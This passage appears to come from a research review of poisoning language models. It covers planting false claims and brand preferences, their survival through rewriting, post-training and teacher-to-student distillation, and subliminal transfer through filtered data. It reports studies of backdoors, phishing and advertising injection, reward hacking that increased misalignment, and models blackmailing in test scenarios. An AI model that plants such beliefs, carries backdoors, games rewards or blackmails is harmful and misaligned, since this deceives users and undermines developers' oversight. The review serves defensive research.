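| True | Planted | True | True | It has a weak preference that depends on the question format |
| True | True | Neither | Unclear | Training damaged its use of the fact |
| True | True | True | True | The claim is gone or too weak to detect |

A model that has adopted the claim only because of its prompt could also produce the first pattern, so the auditor should remove any system prompt and then challenge the answer. The third pattern is the one a retention score would miss.

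One estimate proves little, because a clean model may also misremember the area. The auditor would need many such tasks and would have to run them on a clean model too. The auditor should also look for wrong answers other than 12,200. In the bushfire experiment, Tian and Rizoiu asked how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires, then checked whether the answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true number was 24. As training went on, models exposed to the false posts gave the figure of 183 less often, falling from 22 to 3 of 48 replies, but wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text got 68 wrong, so much of the error did not come from the posts.

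### Finished models and pretraining

Slocum and colleagues planted their facts in finished chat models, at a far higher concentration than someone posting on the web could achieve. Beliefs that survive a debate in these experiments might still not survive SFT.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that late planting can distort belief tests. After SDF, a finished Qwen3-14B became more likely to treat unrelated invented things as real. For example, it gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Probes trained on the original model also became less accurate. Some apparent belief in a planted fact may therefore be general credulity. An auditor can check for this by asking about invented things that the documents never mentioned.

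To get closer to real pretraining, Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of the same model on a mixture of synthetic documents and educational web text, then applied SFT with 200,000 examples. The documents described an AI with a strong concern for animal welfare and mentioned several invented names. After SFT, the model put the probability that those names were real at about 95%, compared with 53% for a control model trained without the documents. For unrelated invented names, its estimate was only 5 points above the control's.

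The planted behaviour was less pronounced. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 46 for expressing the concern for animals, compared with 29 for the control and 66 for a model trained on the documents after SFT. We would expect this pattern if post-training suppresses what a model does more than what it has learned. However, the two scores measure different things, and the researchers did not report either score from before SFT.

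They also took the weight change that SDF had produced in a base model and added it to the finished model. Across five false facts, belief reached 82 on a 100-point scale, compared with 93 for SDF on the finished model and 10 for the unmodified one. Beliefs learned before post-training can therefore affect a finished model, but this method never exposes them to post-training, which might remove them.

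A further experiment used a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that another team had trained on documents about how an AI should behave. Before SFT, this model blackmailed in a test scenario 0% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model. After SFT, the rates were 31.5% and 37%, and after reinforcement learning they were 32.5% and 45%. When Nutter and colleagues added the weight change from training on those documents to the finished control model, its blackmail rate fell to 0.2%. A finished model could therefore still express the learned disposition, so ordinary post-training must have weakened or overridden it in the model trained on the documents. We can't tell from these results which of the two happened, and they concern a disposition rather than a factual belief.

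A belief that passes every test of depth may still affect later training in unexpected ways. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of solving the task) as acceptable. The model then defended this view in tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues. Other models become more generally misaligned after learning to reward hack, and the researchers hoped the new belief would prevent this. Instead, after reinforcement learning taught reward hacking, models trained on the documents were more misaligned than models that had not seen them, with misalignment scores of 0.37–0.55 against 0.25–0.36.

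Documents linking reward hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning did have the intended effect after the same training. Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF creates new associations more reliably than it overrides old ones. If this also holds for planted facts, a preference for an obscure product could influence what a model learns later, while the Texas claim might change the model's answers but leave the older association largely in place.

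## Planted claims in synthetic data and teacher answers

A planted claim can reach a second model that never trains on the attacker's page if a first model writes the claim into the second model's training text. A first model that rewrites web pages can copy the claim from the page without having learned it, but one that answers questions can pass the claim on only if it has learned it and someone asks about the subject.

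### Rewriting web pages

Developers rewrite web text because much of it is noisy and good text is becoming scarce. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, 2024) introduced WRAP, in which an ordinary chat model paraphrases web pages in a set style, such as that of Wikipedia or of questions and answers. Training on the originals and paraphrases together made pretraining about three times faster on a noisy web dataset. *AFCS* (2026) describes synthetic rewriting as increasingly common in pretraining, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) presents a rephrased dataset of 486 billion tokens.

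Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives paraphrasing. They inserted it into the comment sections of saved web pages that had passed all their filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page in pieces of up to 225 words. The prompt asked for "high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". They tested all four attacks from Zhang and colleagues' study.

| Poison | Pages | What had to survive | Survived |
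|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | The trigger and the garbled text | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| A claim that one thing is better than a similar one | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

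With 300 pages, chance alone puts a margin of about 5 points on either side of the 65.3%.

Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. Random characters have no meaning to keep, and they are not Wikipedia English. A repeated question has a meaning, but the attack needs an exact match, so any rewording breaks it. In the harmful exchanges, most of the content survived paraphrasing but most of the triggers did not. A claim that Citroen is better than Renault is ordinary prose and does not depend on exact wording.

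Some rewriting prompts explicitly tell the model to keep the factual claims in the source text. *KItCAT* (2026) reproduces one that includes the instruction "Do not remove, alter, or add any factual information." A model that follows it will keep planted false claims along with the true ones.

Graf and colleagues do not explain what happened to the other third of the claims. The rewriter may have drifted from its source. In examples from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a small model without special training turned pages into generic advice or summaries, but it stayed much closer to the original after training with a reward for faithfulness. If drift explains the missing claims, more faithful rewriters will preserve more of them.

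If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would need about half as many posts again to place the same number of claims. But WRAP keeps the originals, so each paraphrase is an extra copy. The KItCAT researchers used nine styles of paraphrase. If each style preserved a claim 65.3% of the time, one comment would become

$$1+9\times 0.653\approx 6.9$$

statements on average. They would all be worded differently, so a duplicate filter would probably miss them. Varied wording also helps a model learn a claim, as Wei and colleagues found with biographies and Slocum and colleagues with planted facts.

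Rewriting can also change the poison's form. The claim survived in question-and-answer form on 34.3% of the pages and in some other form, presumably plain prose, on another 31%. In Hu and colleagues' backdoor experiment, a rule stated in prose was far more effective after post-training than the same rule shown in dialogues. If this also holds for beliefs, a rewriter would sometimes convert the attacker's text into a more durable form.

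A rewriter may even make a claim sound more certain. *FACTWASH* (2026) examines how AI systems can turn hearsay into plain fact when they write notes to memory. When the researchers asked a model whether such notes would mislead a later reader, it missed 14 of the 20 that a person had flagged, often explaining that the core fact was intact. A check like this would approve a planted claim for the same reason.

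### When the rewriter disagrees with the page

Graf and colleagues tested only preferences, and a well-known falsehood may fare worse. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 22 versions of language models summarise pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One claim agreed with what models generally hold to be true and the other contradicted it. The models only had to report what each document said, but every model reported the contradicting claims less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

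The size of the gap depended on the subject. When the models had to answer a question from the document in one sentence, the average gap across 19 open models was 30.6 points for health, science and social bias, 9.5 for other facts and mathematics, and 0.5 for subjective claims. With the basic summary prompt, every model reported at least 86.6% of the subjective claims faithfully.

A preference for Citroen is probably closest to the subjective claims, while the Texas claim belongs with the other facts and vaccine misinformation with the health claims. The 65.3% survival rate is therefore probably too high for the Texas and vaccine claims, although summarising a document is a different task from paraphrasing it. Most of the open models had their smallest gaps when they had to copy a document's conclusion almost word for word.

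Post-training increased the effect. One 70-billion-parameter model faithfully summarised 90.9% of the contradicting documents on health, science and bias after SFT, but only 36.3% after DPO. In 46.9% of cases, the DPO version stated the opposite of the source without noting the change. If used to rewrite documents, such a model would correct some false claims without readers of the output knowing.

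Models responded more mildly to real posts. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 health-misinformation posts, and with the basic prompt the models misreported 37.2–45.7% of them. They mostly softened the claims, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims", and reversed a claim in only 2 of 4,592 responses. Much of the misinformation would therefore still reach a corpus, but in weaker form.

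All this assumes that the rewriter has learned the truth. A rewriter that already held the planted belief might copy the false claim and soften or reverse the true one. The experiment did not test this, but the prediction follows from the pattern the researchers found.

Synthetic text also contains many errors that no attacker planted. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), a model writes new documents based on existing ones. An estimated 15.09% of the new documents contained factual errors in a smaller run, and 8.65% did in a larger one. A false statement in such data is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

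### Answering a general set of questions

When a model answers questions without a source page, any planted claim in its answers has to come from the model itself. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied a setup in which a developer collects questions from public datasets or users, has a poisoned model answer them, and trains a new model on the answers. They measured the infection rate, the share of answers that contain the planted content.

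The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. They planted an opinion of Donald Trump, the claim that the mathematical constant $e$ is 3.14 (it is about 2.718), or the claim that OpenAI is the best technology company. They then asked the poisoned models other questions from the same general datasets.

Ordinary poison almost never appeared in the answers. The paper's text puts the infection rate below 0.1%, but its results table has some higher figures. The false value of $e$ appeared in 1.10% of answers when the researchers planted it as standalone text and in 0.22% when they planted it as questions and answers. The opinion of Trump appeared in 0.20% of answers in the question-and-answer format. The other three rates were between zero and 0.06%.

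Two of those three low rates are weak evidence about spreading, because they come from the OpenAI claim, which the poisoned models had hardly learned. The models made this claim in at most 5.26% of direct tests, apparently one question out of 19. The false value of $e$ is a better test, because the models gave it in 84% or 100% of direct tests and still rarely wrote it elsewhere.

Liang and colleagues attribute the low rates to how few questions concern a planted topic. They searched more than 4.3 million queries in three datasets and found that at most 0.24% did. Poisoning 40% of the first model's training data instead of 2% would make the model more likely to give the planted answer when asked about the topic, but the attacker can't change how often the topic comes up, because the developer chooses the questions.

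That explanation does not fully account for the highest infection rate, since 1.10% is more than four times the largest topic share. Some answers must have contained the false value even though their questions were not counted as on-topic. For example, a compound interest calculation can use $e$ even when the question does not ask for its value.

### How many planted examples to expect

If a developer collects $N$ answers, a share $s$ of the questions concern the planted topic, and the model states the claim in a share $r$ of its answers to those questions, then the expected number of planted examples is

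$$E=N\,s\,r.$$

One of the datasets contains 939,343 queries, of which 0.09% concerned a planted topic:

$$E=939{,}343\times 0.0009\times r\approx 845\,r.$$

A model that always stated the claim would produce about 845 planted examples, and one that stated it half the time would produce about 423. The table gives the same calculation for all the published topic shares. The share in the last row rounds to 0.00%, so it could be anything below 0.005%.

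| Queries | Share on topic | Examples if $r$ = 100% | $r$ = 50% | $r$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 939,343 | 0.09% | 845 | 423 | 85 |
| 160,800 | 0.23% | 370 | 185 | 37 |
| 939,343 | 0.24% | 2,254 | 1,127 | 225 |
| 3,201,061 | 0.00% | under 160 | under 80 | under 16 |

The formula leaves out claims in answers to other questions. If the model also states the claim in a share $u$ of those answers, the total is

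$$E=N\left[s\,r+(1-s)\,u\right].$$

Even a small $u$ matters because nearly all questions are off-topic. A $u$ of 0.1% would add about 938 examples in the first row, more than all the on-topic answers.

For preferences, $r$ should again be the difference from a clean model.

### Whether a tiny share is enough

Liang and colleagues conclude that the answers are clean enough to leave the next model largely unaffected. They base this on the share of contaminated answers, but the total of 845 is more than the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in pretraining. However, Slocum and colleagues usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 full documents to plant a false fact in a finished model, so 845 short answers may be too few for well-known facts.

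The off-topic answers may not protect the student much, because an answer about Python does not contradict a claim about Texas. The competition comes from on-topic answers that state the truth. If a student simply reproduced the frequencies in its data, it would state the claim with probability

$$\frac{N\,s\,r}{N\,s}=r,$$

the same rate as its teacher, whatever the value of $s$. In this simplified picture, a small $s$ helps only if it leaves too few examples to learn from. A real student also starts with what it learned in its own pretraining, which should work against the Texas claim but hardly at all against a preference for an obscure brand.

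The researchers tested several generations by fine-tuning five models in succession, each on the previous one's answers. For ordinary poison, the success rate fell sharply after the first model. But each synthetic dataset seems to have contained only 5,000 answers, since every published infection rate for these claims is a multiple of 0.02%. At the published topic shares, a dataset of that size would include at most about 12 on-topic questions. The experiment therefore shows that a belief fades when the student sees a handful of examples, but not what happens when it sees hundreds.

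Poison designed to spread raised the infection rate to tens of percent in most of the experiments.

### Distilling a biased teacher

A developer who wants a small model for one kind of task will ask the teacher about that task many times. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 10,000 examples covering 20 tasks. In 25 examples (0.25%), a product-review summary included an advertisement for an invented company called Gibble.

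The resulting teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries. It then answered 5,000 questions, 500 for each of ten tasks including review summaries. A 2-billion-parameter student trained on these answers advertised Gibble in 76.9% of its review summaries. Neither model advertised Gibble in other tasks, even closely related ones such as summarising film reviews.

The formula explains much of the contrast with Liang and colleagues' results. Review summaries made up 10% of the questions, so the student's training data contained about

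$$5{,}000\times 0.10\times 0.694\approx 347$$

advertisements. That topic share is more than 40 times as large as any in the general datasets. The low infection rates therefore don't carry over to a developer who distils a specialised model for shopping advice.

In another version of the attack, 50 poisoned examples covered many tasks. On the student's ten tasks, the teacher advertised Gibble in 69.2% of its answers and the student did so in 73.6%. On 50 tasks that neither model had trained on, the rates were 5.6% for the teacher and 33.4% for the student. The student may have advertised more widely because advertisements appeared in roughly two-thirds of its training examples, compared with 0.5% of the teacher's.

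### Text and probabilities

Chaudhari and colleagues distilled some students from the teacher's written answers and others from its probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens at each position. On the targeted task, the advertising rate was 4.2 points higher for students trained on probabilities than for those trained on text. In the attack on many tasks, the rate on the ten trained tasks was 72.2% with probabilities and 70.4% with text, but on unseen tasks it was 32.8% with probabilities and 36.6% with text. All of these differences are smaller than the published variation between training runs, so neither method clearly transferred more of the bias.

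Here the teacher wrote the advertisement in most of its answers, so the text already contained nearly everything the student needed. The teacher's probabilities could matter more when it gives a claim some probability but rarely writes it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a backdoor that makes a model refuse requests passed weakly or not at all through sampled text but substantially through probabilities.

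### Why the students were more biased than their teachers

The difference between the teacher's 69.4% and the student's 76.9% is not convincing by itself. Each rate is an average over three runs, with a variation of 9.8 points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student. If these figures are standard deviations, the difference is about as large as its standard error. But the student had the higher rate in every published targeted comparison, including those where teacher and student came from different model families.

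| Planted habit | Teacher → student | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement in review summaries | Gemma 2 9B → Gemma 2 2B | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Advertisement in review summaries | Qwen2 14B → Qwen2 7B | 93.2% | 95.6% |
| Advertisement in review summaries | Qwen2 14B → Gemma 2 2B | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| Advertisement in review summaries | Gemma 2 9B → Qwen2 7B | 55.6% | 74.6% |
| Phishing link in review summaries | Gemma 2 9B → Qwen2 7B | 82.8% | 92.2% |
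| Children's poems set in the United States | Gemma 2 9B → Qwen2 7B | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Meat dishes suggested in recipe reviews | Gemma 2 9B → Qwen2 7B | 46.8% | 72.4% |
| Predictable random numbers in password code | Gemma 2 9B → Qwen2 7B | 75.8% | 88.5% |
| Unverified library in web-scraping code | Gemma 2 9B → Qwen2 7B | 58.0% | 77.0% |

Chaudhari and colleagues point to the model's next-token probabilities. "Gibble" was often among the 64 likeliest next tokens in a poisoned model and never in a clean one. Because this compares a poisoned model with a clean one, it explains why only poisoned models advertise, but not why a student advertises more than its teacher. If these probabilities caused the increase, students trained directly on them should have been consistently more biased than students trained on text, but on unseen tasks they were not.

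A simpler explanation is that the student saw far more advertisements. The teacher trained on 25, or 0.25% of its data, and the student on about 347, or 7%. More exposure raised the teacher's rate too, to above 80% when the researchers tripled the poisoned share of its data to 0.75%.

The models always wrote the most likely next word in the main experiments, which could add to this. Suppose 69% of the summaries in the student's data contain an advertisement and the student can't predict which reviews lead to one. It would then learn a 69% probability for every review, and because that is more than half, it would advertise every time. A student that could partly predict which reviews lead to one would advertise between 69% and 100% of the time.

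If that were the whole explanation, the increase should disappear when the models pick words at random according to their probabilities, but the published results only partly fit this prediction.

| Method of choosing words | Teacher | Student | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest word each time | 56.6% | 66.8% | 10.2 points |
| Search for the likeliest sequence | 58.6% | 70.6% | 12.0 points |
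| Random choice among the 64 likeliest words | 57.4% | 62.0% | 4.6 points |
| Random choice among words covering 95% of the probability | 56.6% | 64.6% | 8.0 points |

The increase was smaller with random choice, as this account predicts, but it did not disappear. With 500 test answers per model, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 4.6-point increase could be due to chance, but the 8.0-point increase probably is not. Greater exposure may explain the increase that remained with random choice.

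Other research on distillation suggests that students can make a bias more consistent. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student that matches a teacher's outputs loses some of the noise in the original data but keeps the teacher's systematic errors. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that a student may amplify a bias that remains in the teacher after an attempt to remove it. Neither paper deals with planted beliefs. A direct test would be to train the teacher's own architecture on the student's 5,000 examples. If that model also ended up near 77%, the cause would be the data rather than the student's smaller size.

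Students that started as base models advertised in 73.4% of review summaries, compared with 66.8% for students that had already been through instruction training. On unseen tasks in the broader attack, the rates were 50.6% and 36.6%. Developers often distil into base models, so the main figures may understate the effect in practice.

### From pretraining poison to a student

In both studies, the poison entered during fine-tuning. Chaudhari and colleagues assume an attacker who controls some of the contractors writing the instruction data. The teacher had received its ordinary instruction training before it saw the 25 advertisements, and no clean training came afterwards that could have weakened the habit. Gibble is also invented, so nothing the models had read contradicted the advertisements.

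Post-training may make $r$ much smaller, because it can weaken a belief planted in pretraining before the teacher answers any questions. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, 0.1% poison raised the score for the attacker's brand by only 2.6 points after SFT. If 845 questions compared the two brands and the model's answers shifted by the same amount, the student would see about 22 more answers in the attacker's favour than from a clean teacher. With a shift of 20 points, about the largest that Zhang and colleagues seem to have found, the number would be 169. Both numbers are rough, because the studies compared the probabilities of prepared sentences rather than counting freely written answers.

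Several 2026 studies examine transfer from teacher to student, but they concern backdoors and start with a teacher that the researchers have already poisoned. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) implanted a backdoor in the teacher with 200 examples and trained students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) assumes an attacker who builds and publishes the teacher, so it does not examine whether the backdoor would have survived post-training.

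*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) found almost no transfer at a low dose. With 1% poisoning, the students in three teacher-student pairs complied with an average of 0.3–2.4% of harmful requests with the trigger and 0.2–2.3% without it, so the trigger made practically no difference. Before distillation, the same students had complied with about 25–33%. A planted belief might behave differently, because any question on the subject can bring it out without a trigger.

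Hu and colleagues followed poison from pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning but did not train a student model, and Graf and colleagues stopped after SFT. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have measured whether a belief planted in pretraining survives post-training and then reaches a student through the teacher's answers.

The experiment would not need new pretraining if the poisoned models from an earlier study were available. A poisoned chat model and a clean one of the same size could answer the same general questions, and two identical student models could each train on one set of answers. The difference between the students' scores on the planted comparison would measure how much of the planted belief transferred. The question set would need to be large, since 5,000 general questions might include only a few on the subject. A null result from so few would be weak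 evidence about training on the millions of questions that a commercial developer can use.

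## Transfer through data that never mentions the belief

The formulas for synthetic data count only the answers that state a planted claim. But a student can also pick up a teacher's trait from data that never mentions the trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. If planted facts spread this way, a developer could delete every false sentence a teacher wrote and the student might still learn the error. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested this with a planted fact.

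### The number-sequence experiment

The main experiment has four steps, as Nief, Fu and colleagues set out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026):

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves an animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
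4. A fresh copy of the same model trains on the remaining replies, without the system prompt, and the researchers then ask for its favourite animal.

In the original study, the filter removed 23–38% of the replies, and each student trained on 10,000 of the rest (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026). Students of an owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline (Gisler, He and Qiu, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, 2026). Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

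Other teams have reproduced the basic result. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B chose the cat in 3.1% of answers before training, 2.9% after training on numbers from a neutral teacher and 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general pattern in the same model, with some differences in effect size. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences also transferred through eight other kinds of training data, including summaries of news stories.

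However, the effect often does not appear. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. The LessWrong post *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* notes that only a few traits transfer, and that these vary with the model, the data and the training settings. A preference for sequoias passed between copies of GPT-4.1 nano through numbers but not through code. The experiments also usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

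### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for the simple case in which a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher and takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher's output. As Vo and colleagues summarise the result, this step cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss, whatever data the student uses.

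A short calculation with squared error shows why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting point, and let the teacher take one small step that lowers its loss $L$ on the trait:

$$\theta_T=\theta_0+\varepsilon d,\qquad d=-\nabla L(\theta_0).$$

On any input, such as a list of numbers, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $\varepsilon Jd$. The matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. A gradient step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by $s$, and the student's loss on the trait by $\Delta L$:

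$$s=\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}Jd,\qquad \Delta L\approx\nabla L\cdot s=-\eta\varepsilon\lVert Jd\rVert^2\le 0.$$

Suppose training a teacher model to prefer owls raised two of its parameters equally, and only the first affects how it continues a list of numbers. Training a student to imitate the teacher's lists will raise the student's first parameter, which moves it partway toward preferring owls.

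If the student starts from a different base model, its $J$ differs from the teacher's, so the square in the formula disappears and the step can raise the loss on the trait as easily as lower it. Even with a shared base, the theorem gives only the direction of the change, which can be zero or tiny, and it covers a single step, while real fine-tuning takes many. The theorem also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, but the main experiment used a system prompt to give the teacher its trait.

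The argument isn't specific to preferences. The result would be the same if $L$ were the loss on sentences saying that California is larger than Texas. A factual belief could therefore transfer in the same way, but the argument doesn't show that the effect would be large enough to change a model's answer.

Experiments with numbers have mostly failed to transfer traits between different base models. Cloud and colleagues, for example, found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. According to Vo and colleagues, though, a student with a different base model can still learn the trait if its behaviour closely matches the teacher's. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found substantially weaker transfer between different models than within one.

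Liu and colleagues measure the signal in each response by how much likelier it becomes when the model has the trait. In simplified form, the gap for a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$G(p,r)=\log P(r\mid p,\text{trait})-\log P(r\mid p,\text{neutral}).$$

Averaged over the responses of a teacher with the trait, this gap is never negative. The gap in a single example barely predicted the effect of training on that example (correlations of 0.05 to 0.27). But when the researchers sorted examples into ten groups and trained a student on each, a group's average gap predicted the shift after 200 steps well (correlations of 0.77 to 0.85), so weak signals can add up. A student from another model family assigns different probabilities to the same numbers, so the gap may be small or absent.

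### What a student can pick up

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its activations. They calculated the average change that the system prompt made to the teacher's activations and used it as a steering vector. When they added this vector to a model without the system prompt, students trained on the number lists it produced acquired the preference. Removing the vector from the prompted teacher prevented nearly all of the transfer.

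Students trained on the numbers learned a similar vector. Reversing the change along that vector removed more than half of the trait's expression. The account also helps explain why some traits fail to transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen, adding the vector never made the untrained model prefer the animal, and the students did not learn those preferences either. Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector explains everything.

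If they are right, a specific fact should be harder to transfer than a liking for cats. A liking for cats can affect any answer about animals, but the Texas claim has to reverse one comparison and leave others unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) argues that most studies use teachers that favour the trait, so their results do not show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. If it acquires only the concept, a student of a teacher with the Texas claim might mention California more often without getting its area wrong. Blank and colleagues provide some evidence against the concept-only explanation, since students that prefer cats never name the cat as their least favourite animal.

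One interpretation, given in lecture notes from MIT, is that these effects amplify tendencies a model already has rather than give it new information. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher model can also pass on new information. They trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of an arbitrary rule that turns four whole numbers into four others. The rule came from a small, randomly generated neural network, so no model could have seen it in pretraining.

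The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to general instructions, and the researchers removed everything that contained digits or words related to the task. A student from the same base trained on this material, and the researchers scored it by

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_k(c_k-a_k)^2}{\sum_k(c_k-m)^2}.$$

Here $c_k$ is the correct number for test item $k$, $a_k$ is the model's answer and $m$ is the average correct number. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always answers $m$ scores 0. The teacher scored 0.92. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens, after the same filtering, scored 0.38. The best simple linear formula scored 0.27, so the student had learned some of the more complicated part of the rule. Two other random rules gave similar but weaker results.

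A student trained only on the written text learned the format of the answers but not their content. It scored 0.00, yet it gave four numbers every time, which the original model did in only 0.1% of cases. Distilling from probabilities may therefore be riskier than distilling from text, at least when the teacher and student share a base model.

This is the closest published case to a planted fact, because the rule was new to the student and answers could be judged right or wrong. But the teacher had trained intensively on that one rule, while a planted claim is usually a single fact among billions of other training sentences.

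In other experiments by the same team, students picked up different kinds of traits:

- After training on ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters, a student's accuracy at the task rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. This worked with written text alone. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers did not improve.
- Students of a teacher with a backdoor answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name and on none of the others, after training on number lists and the teacher's probabilities. With written text alone, the effect needed 50 times as much data and was weaker.
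- Students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

### Faithful paraphrases

Number lists are an unusual kind of training data, but developers often have models paraphrase text. Gisler and colleagues tested whether a paraphrase can carry a preference when it keeps the original meaning. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no words related to the animal.

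Students trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher did, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The increases for elephants and wolves were only 2.6 and 2.1 points. The 3.6-point increase for owls was not statistically significant, although the best-known result with numbers was for owls.

Next, the researchers had the teachers paraphrase sentences that contradicted their preference. A teacher that preferred dolphins rewrote statements such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies". Its students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher that had rewritten the same sentences. For eagles, the difference was 12.8 points. Fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases noticeably softened the criticism, so softening is unlikely to explain the effect.

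But the hostile sentences had little effect on their own. When a neutral teacher paraphrased them, students chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training. The experiment therefore shows that text that doesn't change a preference doesn't block its transfer either, but not that a preference can overcome persuasive evidence. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks might counteract the preference more strongly.

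Facts may behave differently, because direct statements of the truth can counteract a planted answer. Tian and Rizoiu's models stopped giving false capitals after training on the true ones. If a teacher with the Texas claim faithfully paraphrased pages about the two states, the student would also see their true areas. That might outweigh any hidden influence from the teacher's choice of words, but nobody has tested it.

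### Transfer between model families

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats subliminal learning as one form of "covert influence", in which a student model acquires a bias from data that shows little or no trace of it. Some other forms do transfer between model families.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) replaced the number lists with short answers to ordinary requests, such as explaining a technical term or listing tasks for a party. A system prompt gave the teacher a favourable view of Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the subject, or in which another model detected a favourable tone.

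The preferences still passed from Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1. When asked for a favourite of the relevant kind after training on a random nine-tenths of the answers, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of tests, Catholicism in 64%, the United Kingdom in 50% and Stalin in 33%. Models trained on a neutral teacher's answers scored close to zero. The effect varied widely in smaller tests with other students. For Reagan, the success rate was 96% in Qwen3 14B, 74% in Llama 3.1 8B and 6% in Gemma 4 12B.

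The data probably explains the difference from the earlier failures. Different models may continue random numbers differently, but they all learn from human writing which words go with which subjects. The pro-British answers that passed the first filters included a list with "bin liners" and a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful," though a stricter filter later caught both. Draganov and colleagues suggest that such shared associations carry the preference. Their explanation fits the finding that open-ended requests, which leave the teacher more choice of words, transferred the preference better than requests with few reasonable answers.

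*Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post by the same team, concedes that the effect "isn't strictly subliminal" because the text retains associations with the subject. The effect also sometimes missed its target, as when pro-Stalin data produced a love of Lenin. The later study therefore also counts similar subjects, such as Christianity when the target is Catholicism. A preference for one car brand could presumably spread to related brands in the same way. This imprecision would matter more for a fact, because a student that only vaguely associated California with size would not necessarily rank it above Texas.

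Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, use text that no teacher wrote. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), their method scores existing pairs of better and worse answers by how well they agree with a teacher prompted to have the trait, then keeps only selected pairs. Vo and colleagues report that training on this selection can pass the trait to models with a different architecture. Aden-Ali and colleagues suspect that the use of number lists is one reason the original attempts across models mostly failed. The traits they transferred include answering in a particular language, which is a habit rather than a claim about the world.

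### Whether clean data dilutes the effect

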